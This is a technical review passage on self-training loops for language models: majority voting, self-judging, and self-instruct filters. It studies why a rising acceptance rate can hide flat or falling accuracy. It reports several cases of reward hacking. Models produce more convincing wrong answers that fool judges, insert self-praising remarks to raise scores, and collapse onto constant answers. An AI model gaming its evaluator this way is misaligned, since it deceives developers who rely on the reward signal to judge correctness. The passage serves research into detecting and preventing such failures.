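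They attribute this to the Llama model memorising the answers. According to a judge model, the reasoning in the Llama model's correct solutions often did not support the answer. A further experiment replaced a share of the true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Llama model's reward rose almost identically however many labels were false, so its rising acceptance rate was very weak evidence of correctness. Its test results got worse once half the labels were false. The Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% false labels.

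A mistaken majority vote produces this kind of label, so the experiment is a useful guide to voting. However, these false labels stayed fixed, whereas a vote changes along with the model. With actual votes, only the maths-specialised Qwen model held up, in both maths and science. The others failed, some after a temporary gain.

Speed is still an imperfect predictor. A general-purpose Qwen model took 161 steps to saturate on eight science questions, much longer than the Llama model, yet it collapsed when it trained on votes. A fast rise can also be harmless. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly came close to 1 and settled around 0.9, with no collapse over three passes through the data. The model's answers to those problems already agreed with each other, so it had little reward left to gain. Saturation speeds are informative only between runs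 on similar prompts, as the third condition requires.

A model's earlier training can affect whether training on votes works. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion words and word fragments of extra mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning. Training on votes then raised its test accuracy substantially. When the fine-tuning examples contained only the final solutions without the reasoning, training on votes failed as before.

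### When agreement and accuracy rise together

Most of the favourable cases limit which examples the vote can label. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyRL, a method that starts with 2,000 fairly easy maths problems with answers and 18,000 harder ones without.

1. The model trains on the easy problems with their true answers.
2. It answers each hard problem several times. If every answer is the same, that answer becomes the label.
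3. If the answers differ slightly, the model reviews them and picks one. The limit on disagreement is strict: with two competing answers, one must account for about 91% of the samples.
4. Problems with more disagreement wait for a later round.
5. The model trains on the labelled problems, old and new, and then tries the remaining ones again.

The share of hard problems on which all answers match is an acceptance rate per prompt. Yu and colleagues report that label quality improved steadily while the selected problems became harder. This is stronger evidence than a rising acceptance rate alone, because harder problems should have made the labels worse. The true answers also stay in the training set throughout, so a model that answered "0" to everything would lose reward on the 2,000 easy problems. A pure voting loop would not penalize that model.

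A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.6% on five maths tests before training, 37.1% after the first round and 40.3% after the third. Training with ordinary supervised rewards gave 35.7%. The later rounds contributed less than these averages suggest, because 2 of the 3.2 points gained between the first and third rounds came from solving three more problems on a 30-question exam. The largest improvement outside mathematics was in science questions, where the average rose from 15.6% to 19.4% over the same rounds.

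Shafayat and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also progressed from easy to hard problems on artificial tasks such as addition, copying text and solving mazes. These tasks suit the approach because their difficulty grows in small steps. A model that reliably adds short numbers will often be right about slightly longer ones, so most of its new labels are correct.

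Label accuracy is harder to interpret if the system also writes its own questions. In R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025), as He and colleagues describe it, one model writes problems, and another solves them and trains on its own majority-vote answers. The question writer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. This design keeps agreement low, so a flat acceptance rate doesn't mean the solver has stopped improving.

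Label accuracy can fall while the solver gets better. Suppose its votes are right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and four fifths of the questions are easy. Then 82% of its labels are correct. If it improves to 95% and 60%, but four fifths of the questions are now hard, only 67% are correct. Separating the solver's improvement from the change in question difficulty requires a fixed set of questions with known answers.

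### What separates stable runs from collapsed ones

The clearest difference is whether the current model can change its own labels. Several experiments used the same kind of vote but varied this, or the number and difficulty of the prompts.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Prompts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Current model | 17,398 | Collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Starting model, fixed | 17,398 | Stable |
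| Shafayat and colleagues | Current model | Easiest third | Stable for three passes |
| *Co-rewarding* | Current model, on reworded questions | About 14,100 | Collapse |
| *Co-rewarding* | Slowly updated copy of the model | About 14,100 | Stable |
| He and colleagues | Current model | 32 or 128 | Stable for 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Current model | 512 or more | Collapse |

Fixed labels remove the reward for giving every problem the same answer. If the starting model labelled one problem 12 and another 45, answering "0" to both earns nothing. Shafayat and colleagues found that models trained on fixed labels performed about as well as models trained on fresh votes did at their best. However, fixed labels keep the starting model's mistakes.

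Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compromise by taking votes from a slowly updated copy of the model being trained. The labels' accuracy against true answers improved steadily with the slow copy and stayed nearly flat with a fixed one. With votes from the current model, accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. If the model collapsed to a constant answer and the slow copy caught up with it, that answer would still earn full reward, so slow updating probably delays the failure rather than ruling it out.

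Rewording the question is weaker protection. The vote on a reworded problem is used to label the original, and vice versa. This worked on an easier set of 7,500 problems but not on DAPO, and a model that answers "0" to everything also passes this test.

These methods still do worse than training with true answers. On competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 71.2% to 73.4% with ordinary votes, 77.8% with the slow copy and 83.6% with true answers. On GSM8K, the slow copy appeared to beat true answers, 91.9% to 85.1%. But the untrained model scored only 26% there, far below its score on the much harder competition problems, so much of that gain presumably came from learning the expected answer format.

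Small training sets help for a different reason. With 32 problems, the model in He and colleagues' experiments soon agreed with itself on all of them, which left nothing to reward. By then its outputs had moved about half as far from the original model's as they did with 512 problems. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model still disagrees with itself, and giving every problem the same answer is one way to reach agreement on all of them. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems probably applies only to that small model, since Shafayat and colleagues' larger one trained on 919 problems for ten passes without collapsing.

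He and colleagues also chose 32 training problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The acceptance rate climbed towards 100% and the accuracy of the labels fell to zero, but the model's accuracy on two separate competition tests improved. The wrong labels can't have taught it to solve the test problems. Training may have made it more consistent on other problems where it already favoured the correct answer, and He and colleagues cite a study that attributes early gains of this kind to learning the output format. Improvement on new problems is therefore weak evidence that the majority answers were right.

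The starting model also matters. He and colleagues trained seven models on votes, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards matched what an answer key would have given. The models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach that point, and those that took longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues recommend this test as a way to choose a model with less than a fifth of the computation of full training runs. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define the measure by comparing rewards with true answers.

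## Filters in which the model judges its own answers

Instead of counting votes, a developer can show the model a question and an answer it wrote earlier, and ask it for a score or a verdict on whether the answer is good. This works even for essays and advice, where no two samples match closely enough for votes to be counted. But the model has no reference answer, so it would have to work out for itself whether the answer is right. It often seems to rate the answer on how plausible it looks instead.

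### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a training loop on this idea with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses to instructions and on 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
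2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average counts. A response earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on. The fourth point requires it to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective".
4. The best and worst responses to each prompt form a pair, unless their scores are equal. Training makes the better one more probable and the worse one less probable.

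After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The model also seemed to become a better judge. When it compared two responses that people had ranked, it agreed with their ranking 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But people had written those responses, so the test doesn't measure whether the model had become more lenient towards its own.

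Some of the gain may reflect the judges' preferences, since the average response more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer responses tend to get higher marks. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. However, when the researchers compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. They left open whether a model could learn to exploit its own grading.

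Like best-of-N selection, this loop has no acceptance rate to track. Later experiments set a pass mark.

### Two reasons for a self-judge to accept more

When a model judges its own answers, retraining changes both the answers and the judge. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 85%. To separate the two causes, a developer can have the old model judge the new model's answers. If the old model accepts 80% of them, 20 of the 25 percentage points come from the change in the answers and the other 5 come from the change in the judge.

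Those 20 points could come from improvement, or from exploitation, where the model gives wrong answers that the old judge is more likely to accept. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of which answers are correct.

### More convincing, not more correct

Zhou (2026) measured all of this on GSM8K in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Zhou switched off the models' usual reasoning and had them return only a final answer with a brief trace of the working. This held the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to about 20%, which left many wrong answers for the judge to catch.

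Zhou ran two rounds. In each, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored them from 0 to 1. An answer counted as accepted if it scored at least 0.5. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones.

A program then checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the answer key. Zhou calls this held-out check a hidden anchor because neither the judge nor the training process had access to the key.

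Over three runs, the average acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Combining these accuracy figures with the error rates from the most conservative of the three runs gives the following breakdown:

| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 209 | 202 |
| Correct and accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong and accepted | 515 | 723 |
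| All accepted | 716 | 918 |

Wrong answers account for the entire rise. The false-positive rate went from 65.1% to 90.6%, while the true-positive rate stayed at about 96%. A developer who corrected the final acceptance rate with the judge's original error rates would have estimated accuracy at 92%. This severely violates the second condition, that error rates stay stable.

Judge drift explains little of the rise. Zhou also had the starting model, as a fixed judge, grade wrong answers from before and after training on a sample of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Since the judge was the same, the answers must have changed. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly presented but had arithmetic mistakes, and were shorter on average than those that passed before.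 Length and formatting therefore don't explain why they passed.

Zhou repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. Because the training method was the same in both cases, the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

### The same pattern with separate judges

If more convincing answers are enough to cause inflation, it should also appear when the judge is a separate, fixed model. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* with 12 pairings of a small Qwen model and a fixed judge, using GRPO on GSM8K. Acceptance of answers to 200 held-out questions rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over runs, never rose by more than 4 points and often fell. In one pairing, acceptance went from 57% to 91% while accuracy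 fell from 33% to 25%.

One of the answers that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted was about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly and set up the right sum, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

In Wang's control runs, training on the answer key raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so for that model the judge was the problem. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so its flat accuracy may be due to too little training or too small a model rather than to the judge.

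Accuracy during training can mislead here too. The answers the models sampled in training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, rising from 23% to 47% in one case. In the four cases Wang checked, this was mostly because the samples converged on the answer the model would already have given with the randomness turned off. The accuracy of that answer had hardly changed.

### Can a second judge catch the errors?

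An obvious remedy is to have another model judge the answers, preferably one that comes from a different developer and misses different errors. Zhou had several models judge the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter model gave before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | TPR − FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (self) | 65% | 91% | 0.06 |
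| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Self, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.09 |

Training had used only the model's own verdicts, yet every other judge also began accepting wrong answers more often. Even a panel that required all three judges to agree accepted more than half of the wrong answers. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47%.

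Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept them, and so does any panel whose rule never counts an extra "yes" against an answer. Training the model to win the panel's unanimous approval made the problem worse. The panel's acceptance rate for the model's wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a fourth judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

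Better judges do help. In Wang's experiments, the larger judge within each family was harder to fool. Near the end of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 99% of the smallest model's wrong answers, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47%. But size is a poor guide across families, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89%. A better guide was how well the judge separated right from wrong answers before training, which had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how far the model later fooled it.

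The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhou had Llama 3.1 pick the best of 16 programs for each problem from a fixed pool. Its approval rate for the selected programs was 11 points below their pass rate on real tests under a strict prompt, and 72 points above it under a lenient one.

Judges of this kind can miss flaws much more obvious than a wrong sum. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that they can accept answers that are almost empty. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examined two trained coding models, one rewarded by an AI judge and the other by running its programs. Both models generated many new programs that were not valid code, which a simple syntax check would have exposed, yet the scores from AI judges stayed high.

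### Why the gap is largest when accuracy is low

The formula for the acceptance rate gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy directly:

A − p = (1 − p) · FPR − p · (1 − TPR)

With any filter, the gap can't be larger than 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong, because acceptance can't exceed 100%. Zhou's models came close to that limit, which is the interesting result.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
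|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8 billion, GSM8K, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4 billion, altered GSM8K problems, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4 billion, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the judge was slightly too strict. The gap in the third row is small because the model made few mistakes, although the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. If a developer then moved to harder prompts, the model could make more mistakes and the gap could widen, even with the same judge.

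Inflation also depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both writer and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly and the false-positive rate didn't rise, so one run without inflation is weak evidence that the next will avoid it.

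Most of this evidence comes from grade-school mathematics, with reasoning switched off so that the model would make errors. Few developers would train a mathematics model that way. The result applies most directly to tasks where a model often fails even at its full ability.

### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when acting as a judge, yet it approved most of the wrong answers it was shown. It still approved 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer when in doubt.

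Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, and accepted the reviewed answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate dropped to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the sample of 128 questions. The judge could see the answer under review throughout, so hiding it was unnecessary. Zhou attributes the drop to committing to an answer first. The stricter acceptance rule probably helped too, because it prevents the judge from accepting an answer that differs from its own.

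This should work because a judge that reaches its answer independently will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the same problems, which is about 7% here. The rate of 71.9% is far higher, which suggests that seeing the answer influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

The remedy also worked during training. In Zhou's version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This kept the acceptance rate from becoming misleading, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

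The judge must be able to solve the task, which is a serious restriction. On the programming problems, writing a solution first narrowed the gap between an 8-billion-parameter judge's approval and real test results from 37.8 to 22.7 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 58.8 to 63.7 points. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet extend to essays.

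A filter of this kind also fails when the judge repeats the writer's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that answer questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows a finding. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers they had written. When a model solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. If a judge gets around 80% of such questions wrong, it could accept up to around 80% of wrong answers.

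Jin and colleagues used a narrower check. The model finds a rival answer and identifies a visual detail that would distinguish it from the original. It then inspects the image for that detail with both answers hidden, and the original is accepted only if the observation supports it. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer.

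### Does a model favour its own answers?

A model that judges its own answers may also be biased toward them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. Every model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. This included two Qwen models whose answers were the weakest on the panel, though they still ranked most competitors' answers above their own.

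A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to distinguish the two. Models favoured their own incorrect answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

A judge can also seem to favour its own answers when a question is hard, because it may accept any plausible mistake, no matter which model made it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats those of an equally capable model. In a related comparison, Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how believable each model's mistakes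 were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

A constant bias of this kind, like a leaky test suite, inflates the acceptance rate from the start but doesn't make it climb. The greater danger is that mistakes survive. Jin and colleagues had models check and revise their answers over five turns, without any retraining. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and the models corrected at most 6%.

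### Known answers for a few prompts

Self-judging can accompany large gains in accuracy before it fails. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model "Is the answer correct?" about its own GSM8K solutions. They gave higher rewards to solutions for which the model assigned a higher probability to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching that of a model trained with the answer key.

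Much of that rise probably reflects a change in how the model presented its answers, since the scoring program counted only those in a marked box. The same untrained model scored 87% under the test conditions in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), so it could evidently solve most of the problems already. Zhou's and Wang's models had less of this hidden ability to recover, which may be why their accuracy stayed flat.

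When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

For some of the training prompts, the researchers showed the judge the correct answer before asking for its verdict. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly at 1%. One percent of the GSM8K training set is about 75 problems, so this precaution takes little effort. However, the result comes from one model on one easy dataset, and it is unclear why so few known answers were enough to keep accuracy nearly stable.

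*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar precaution for models that predict how a computer system will respond to an action. During training, the model learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. The Qwen team combined the judge's scores with pass/fail checks by a program, in a ratio of nine to one. It also instructed the judge to require exact matches for any content with only one possible value, so that self-praise there would not raise the score.

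### What happens when the judge is retrained

Direct tests of judge drift are scarce. Rentschler and Roberts compared a judge that changed along with the model to a frozen copy of the starting model, and found little difference in accuracy. The comparison covered training of ordinary length, so it doesn't rule out drift in longer runs. The collapse under majority voting shows that a filter can change with the model until it accepts nonsense. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that a judge and a model that adapt to each other with no outside reference may settle on the same shortcuts.

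If the judge is frozen, progress may stop at the ceiling that harsimony described. Chu and colleagues retrain the judge every round, never on its own verdicts but on pairs of answers whose ranking they can set in advance. In one kind of pair, an answer from the model trained to solve tasks ranks above an answer from the model trained only to write tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from separately solved parts ranks above one written in a single attempt.

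These assumptions are imperfect. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside judge, preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round comparisons, but in 70% to 80% of later ones. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model improved for ten rounds, from 44.9% to 54.4% on tests with checkable answers. With a frozen judge, it improved at a similar rate for about three rounds, then levelled off and finished at 52.7%. The judge was a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, so this isn't quite self-judging. The researchers also used the test scores to decide when to stop each run, so the final figures are somewhat inflated.

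Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, used the retraining loop to train a model as a judge. The 11-billion-parameter model, which handles images as well as text, produced pairs of responses to questions about images. For open-ended questions, it deliberately introduced errors into one response. For short-answer questions, the researchers took the model's most common answer as the better one. The model then judged each pair in both orders, and the filter kept its reasoning only if the model chose the intended response both times.

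The share of data that passed rose from 19% to 43% over the course of training. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, an outside test of judging ability with labels from people and other AI systems, rose from 38.3% to 53.8%. A second outside test showed a smaller gain, from 49.9% to 53.9%, and its safety category barely changed. The rising acceptance rate therefore accompanied real improvement, but it started below chance, since a judge guessing at random would choose the intended response both times on 25% of pairs. Some of the early increase may simply mean that the model stopped favouring whichever response came first.

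## Self-instruct pipelines: filters for novelty and format

The filters described so far are meant to separate good answers from bad ones, with varying success. In self-instruct pipelines, the model also writes the tasks, and the filters mostly check for novelty and format. The acceptance rate therefore mostly measures the share of outputs that are new and correctly formatted.

### How Self-Instruct fills its pool

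Wang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, and a pool of 175 human-written seed tasks, each with one example. The pipeline then repeated four steps:

1. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 writes examples for each new instruction, with an output and, if the task needs one, an input.
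3. The filter drops any instruction that is too similar to one already in the pool, is too long or too short, or mentions things like images that a text model can't handle. It also drops duplicate examples and outputs that just repeat the input.
4. Whatever survives joins the pool.

The Self-Instruct pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 only once, after generating all the data, so any change in the acceptance rate during generation can't have come from a better model. Some later pipelines retrain the model between rounds.

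The similarity rule uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a story about the sea" share five of their six words in order, so they score 5/6, or 0.83. Self-Instruct accepts a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool, so if the poem instruction is already there, it rejects the story instruction, even though that is a different task. "Compose some verse on the ocean" is nearly the same task as the poem instruction, but it passes with a score of 0.17 because the two share only the word "the".

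### Accepted but not correct

In the audit of 200 accepted items, the instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was correct in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%. Errors were most common in the outputs, which the filter hardly checks.

If a good item is one with a correct answer, this filter accepts good and bad items at nearly the same rate. TPR − FPR is then close to zero, so a rise or fall in the acceptance rate provides almost no evidence about correctness.

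GPT-3's answers still improved a great deal. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained on human-written data. Before training, GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not know when to stop. Much of the gain therefore presumably came from learning what an answer looks like, which examples with wrong answers can also teach.

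When people graded the model on practical tasks, the gains from adding more data of the same kind nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Results improved by 10% when Wang and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite all the outputs, which suggests that the data was short of correct answers rather than new tasks.

### Why the rate should fall

Once an instruction enters the pool, the novelty filter rejects any later instruction that is too similar to it. If the model keeps writing the same mix of instructions, the acceptance rate can therefore only hold steady or fall. Suppose a model can write 100,000 clearly different instructions, all equally likely. Every one passes at the start, but only 48% pass once the pool holds 52,445.

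Real models favour some tasks over others, so the share of samples that are new falls faster early on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a theoretical study of loops that generate, check and retrain, analyses a case where a few items are very common and the rest form a long tail. If the probability of the jth most common item is proportional to 1/j², the number of distinct items found grows with the square root of the number of samples. With 100 times as many samples, the model finds 10 times as many distinct items, and the next sample is about a tenth as likely to be new.

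Logs that could test this are scarce, and the ones in *KARL* (2026) are mixed. The project trains agents on model-written questions that require research to answer. Between two rounds, the share of questions left after removing duplicates fell from 94% to 81% on one dataset, as the argument predicts, but rose from 60% to 86% on the other.

The acceptance rate has no such tendency to fall when a filter checks each output separately. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a model trains on shortened versions of its own solutions. The filter accepted 71.75% of 3,200 candidates, and the rate stayed between 70.6% and 73.1% over four consecutive stretches of training. Of the 904 rejected candidates, 826 failed a structural check, for instance because they began mid-thought or repeated themselves.

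### What could make it rise

Ideally, the acceptance rate rises because the model has moved into new subjects. Retraining on varied tasks could plausibly have this effect, but low word overlap is poor evidence for it. Wang and colleagues found many generated instructions that overlapped little with the seeds, which could result from either real variety or nonsense.

Some malformed items pass the filters. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply Self-Instruct's rules in I-SHEEP before the model scores the remaining items. One item that reached scoring asked the model to fill in the blanks in "____ is better than ____", and the answer was "One". Such items could become more common from round to round, but this is only an inference. In Self-Instruct, two of the eight instructions in each prompt come from the model, so an odd one could lead the model to write similar ones. If a pipeline retrained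 the model on these items and the model then wrote more of them, that would be filter exploitation.

Rewording can also raise the rate, because a model can submit the same task many times in different words. A filter that compares meaning should catch more of these repeats. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model wrote 31,777 question-and-answer pairs about German law, and a reviewer prompt with access to the statute kept 23,905 of them, or 75%. Rejections were concentrated among the easier kinds of question, where redundant paraphrases were most common, and all 441 of the hardest kind passed. A pipeline's acceptance rate would therefore rise if it shifted towards hard questions, even if it wrote each kind no better than before.

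Changes to the pipeline itself are the best documented. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) raises the similarity limit from 0.7 to 0.85 to discard fewer instructions, and at that limit the poem and the story could both enter the pool. On one of *KARL*'s datasets, the share of questions that passed the whole pipeline rose from 8.8% to 16.2%, but the second round skipped a quality filter used in the first.

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) shows how much the pipeline can matter for the same outputs. The researchers filtered the outputs of three models, once with a strict filter and once with extra steps that recheck or repair rejected items.

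| Size of the model that wrote the data | Strict filter | With rechecks and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 57.9% | 71.6% |
| 4 billion | 57.8% | 85.8% |
| 8 billion | 57.8% | 88.5% |

The three models look equally good under the strict filter, but with the extra steps the largest appears far better than the smallest. Switching to a larger and stricter judge lowered the smallest model's figure from 71.6% to 59.3%.

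### Adding a score for quality

Most successors keep the novelty rules and add a check on quality. *SeRL* (2025) still uses the 0.7 limit and excludes instructions that contain certain keywords or have fewer than 3 or more than 150 words. It adds a difficulty filter based on how often the model's answers to a new problem agree. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), the model works out an answer while writing each problem, and the pipeline drops the problem if a majority vote over fresh attempts gives a different answer. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a separate 3.8-billion-parameter judge model to score each item and keeps those that score at least 4 out of 5, which also removes malformed instructions.

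In an earlier approach, the model did the scoring. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started from 502,133 passages people had written for the web. For each passage, a Llama model wrote an instruction that the passage might answer, and a copy fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples rated the pairs on a five-point scale. The researchers trained on the top-rated pairs, had the improved model rate the same candidates again, and trained once more. The final selection held 41,821 pairs, or 8% of the candidates.

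The candidates never changed, so any change in the acceptance rate had to come from the judge. To see how well each version judged, one of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and found 20% of them good. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report for this set imply the following rates:

| Judge | Accepted | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 9% | 3% | 44% |
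| After one round | 17% | 44% | 10% | 52% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 21% | 92% | 3% | 88% |

The retrained judge accepted four times as many pairs. It was more lenient towards bad pairs, which counts as judge drift, but it also recognised far more of the good ones, which made it a better judge. Greater leniency is therefore not always a fault, though these figures are rough because the set had only 50 good pairs. Models trained on 100 pairs selected by each version of the judge performed about equally well, with win rates of 35.7% and 37.7% and margins of error of about 3 points.

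Li and colleagues found that training on unselected pairs brought no improvement, however many they used, while training on the top-rated pairs brought steady gains. Selection helped even though about half of the selected pairs were bad, perhaps because four fifths of all the candidates were bad.

I-SHEEP is closer to a full loop because the model writes the tasks, answers them and scores the results. In each round it generates 10,000 items, rates them from 1 to 10 for quality and for following the instruction, and keeps those that score at least 8. The original model then trains on the kept items, and the trained version writes and judges the next round. A change in the pass rate can therefore come from the items or the judge.

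Liang and colleagues tested the models on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. With self-scoring, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model followed 48.2% of the instructions after one round and 54.1% after three. Without self-scoring, the figures were 47.6% and 48.9%. Tripling the data in a single round gave only 50.2%, so more data alone does not explain the gain. The gain may be somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers chose the pass mark partly by how well the model did over the first three rounds.

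The gains soon ran out. On IFEval, the models with up to 14 billion parameters improved for two rounds, the 32-billion-parameter model for three and the largest for five. Other abilities got worse along the way:

- **Conversation.** The largest model's score for follow-up questions fell from 7.6 to 3.5 out of 10 between the third and fourth rounds. Liang and colleagues suspect that this happened because all the training data consisted of single exchanges.
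- **Knowledge.** The smallest model's score on trivia questions fell from 31.2% to 12.5% over three rounds, while its score on one coding test doubled.

Judges presumably reward plausible mistakes here too, but these tasks are too open-ended to have an answer key that could reveal it.

### When new valid items run out

Even a fairly accurate filter becomes less useful as a pool fills up. Avestimehr and colleagues divide a model's outputs into valid items that are new, valid items already in the pool, and invalid items. If M is the share that is valid and new, and U the share that is invalid, then the invalid share of a round's additions is approximately

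f = FPR · U / (TPR · M + FPR · U)

M shrinks as the model uses up the easy valid items, but U does not have to. Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 5%, and all the invalid outputs are different.

| Of 1,000 outputs | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and new | 300 | 20 |
| Valid but already in the pool | 300 | 580 |
| Invalid | 400 | 400 |
| New valid items accepted | 270 | 18 |
| Invalid items accepted | 20 | 20 |
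| Invalid share of additions | 7% | 53% |

The filter is just as accurate in the late round, yet more than half of what it adds is invalid. To keep the invalid share at 7%, the filter's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.33%. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal this problem. It is 56% in both rounds if it counts repeats that pass the validity check. If the pipeline also drops repeats, the rate falls from 29% to 4%, which looks like the normal effect of a growing pool.

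Self-Instruct's filter is less effective because its false positive rate is close to its true positive rate. If the two were equal, 57% of the early additions and 95% of the late ones would be invalid. These figures illustrate the risk in very long runs and are not estimates for Self-Instruct, because a model can invent many valid everyday tasks before it runs out.

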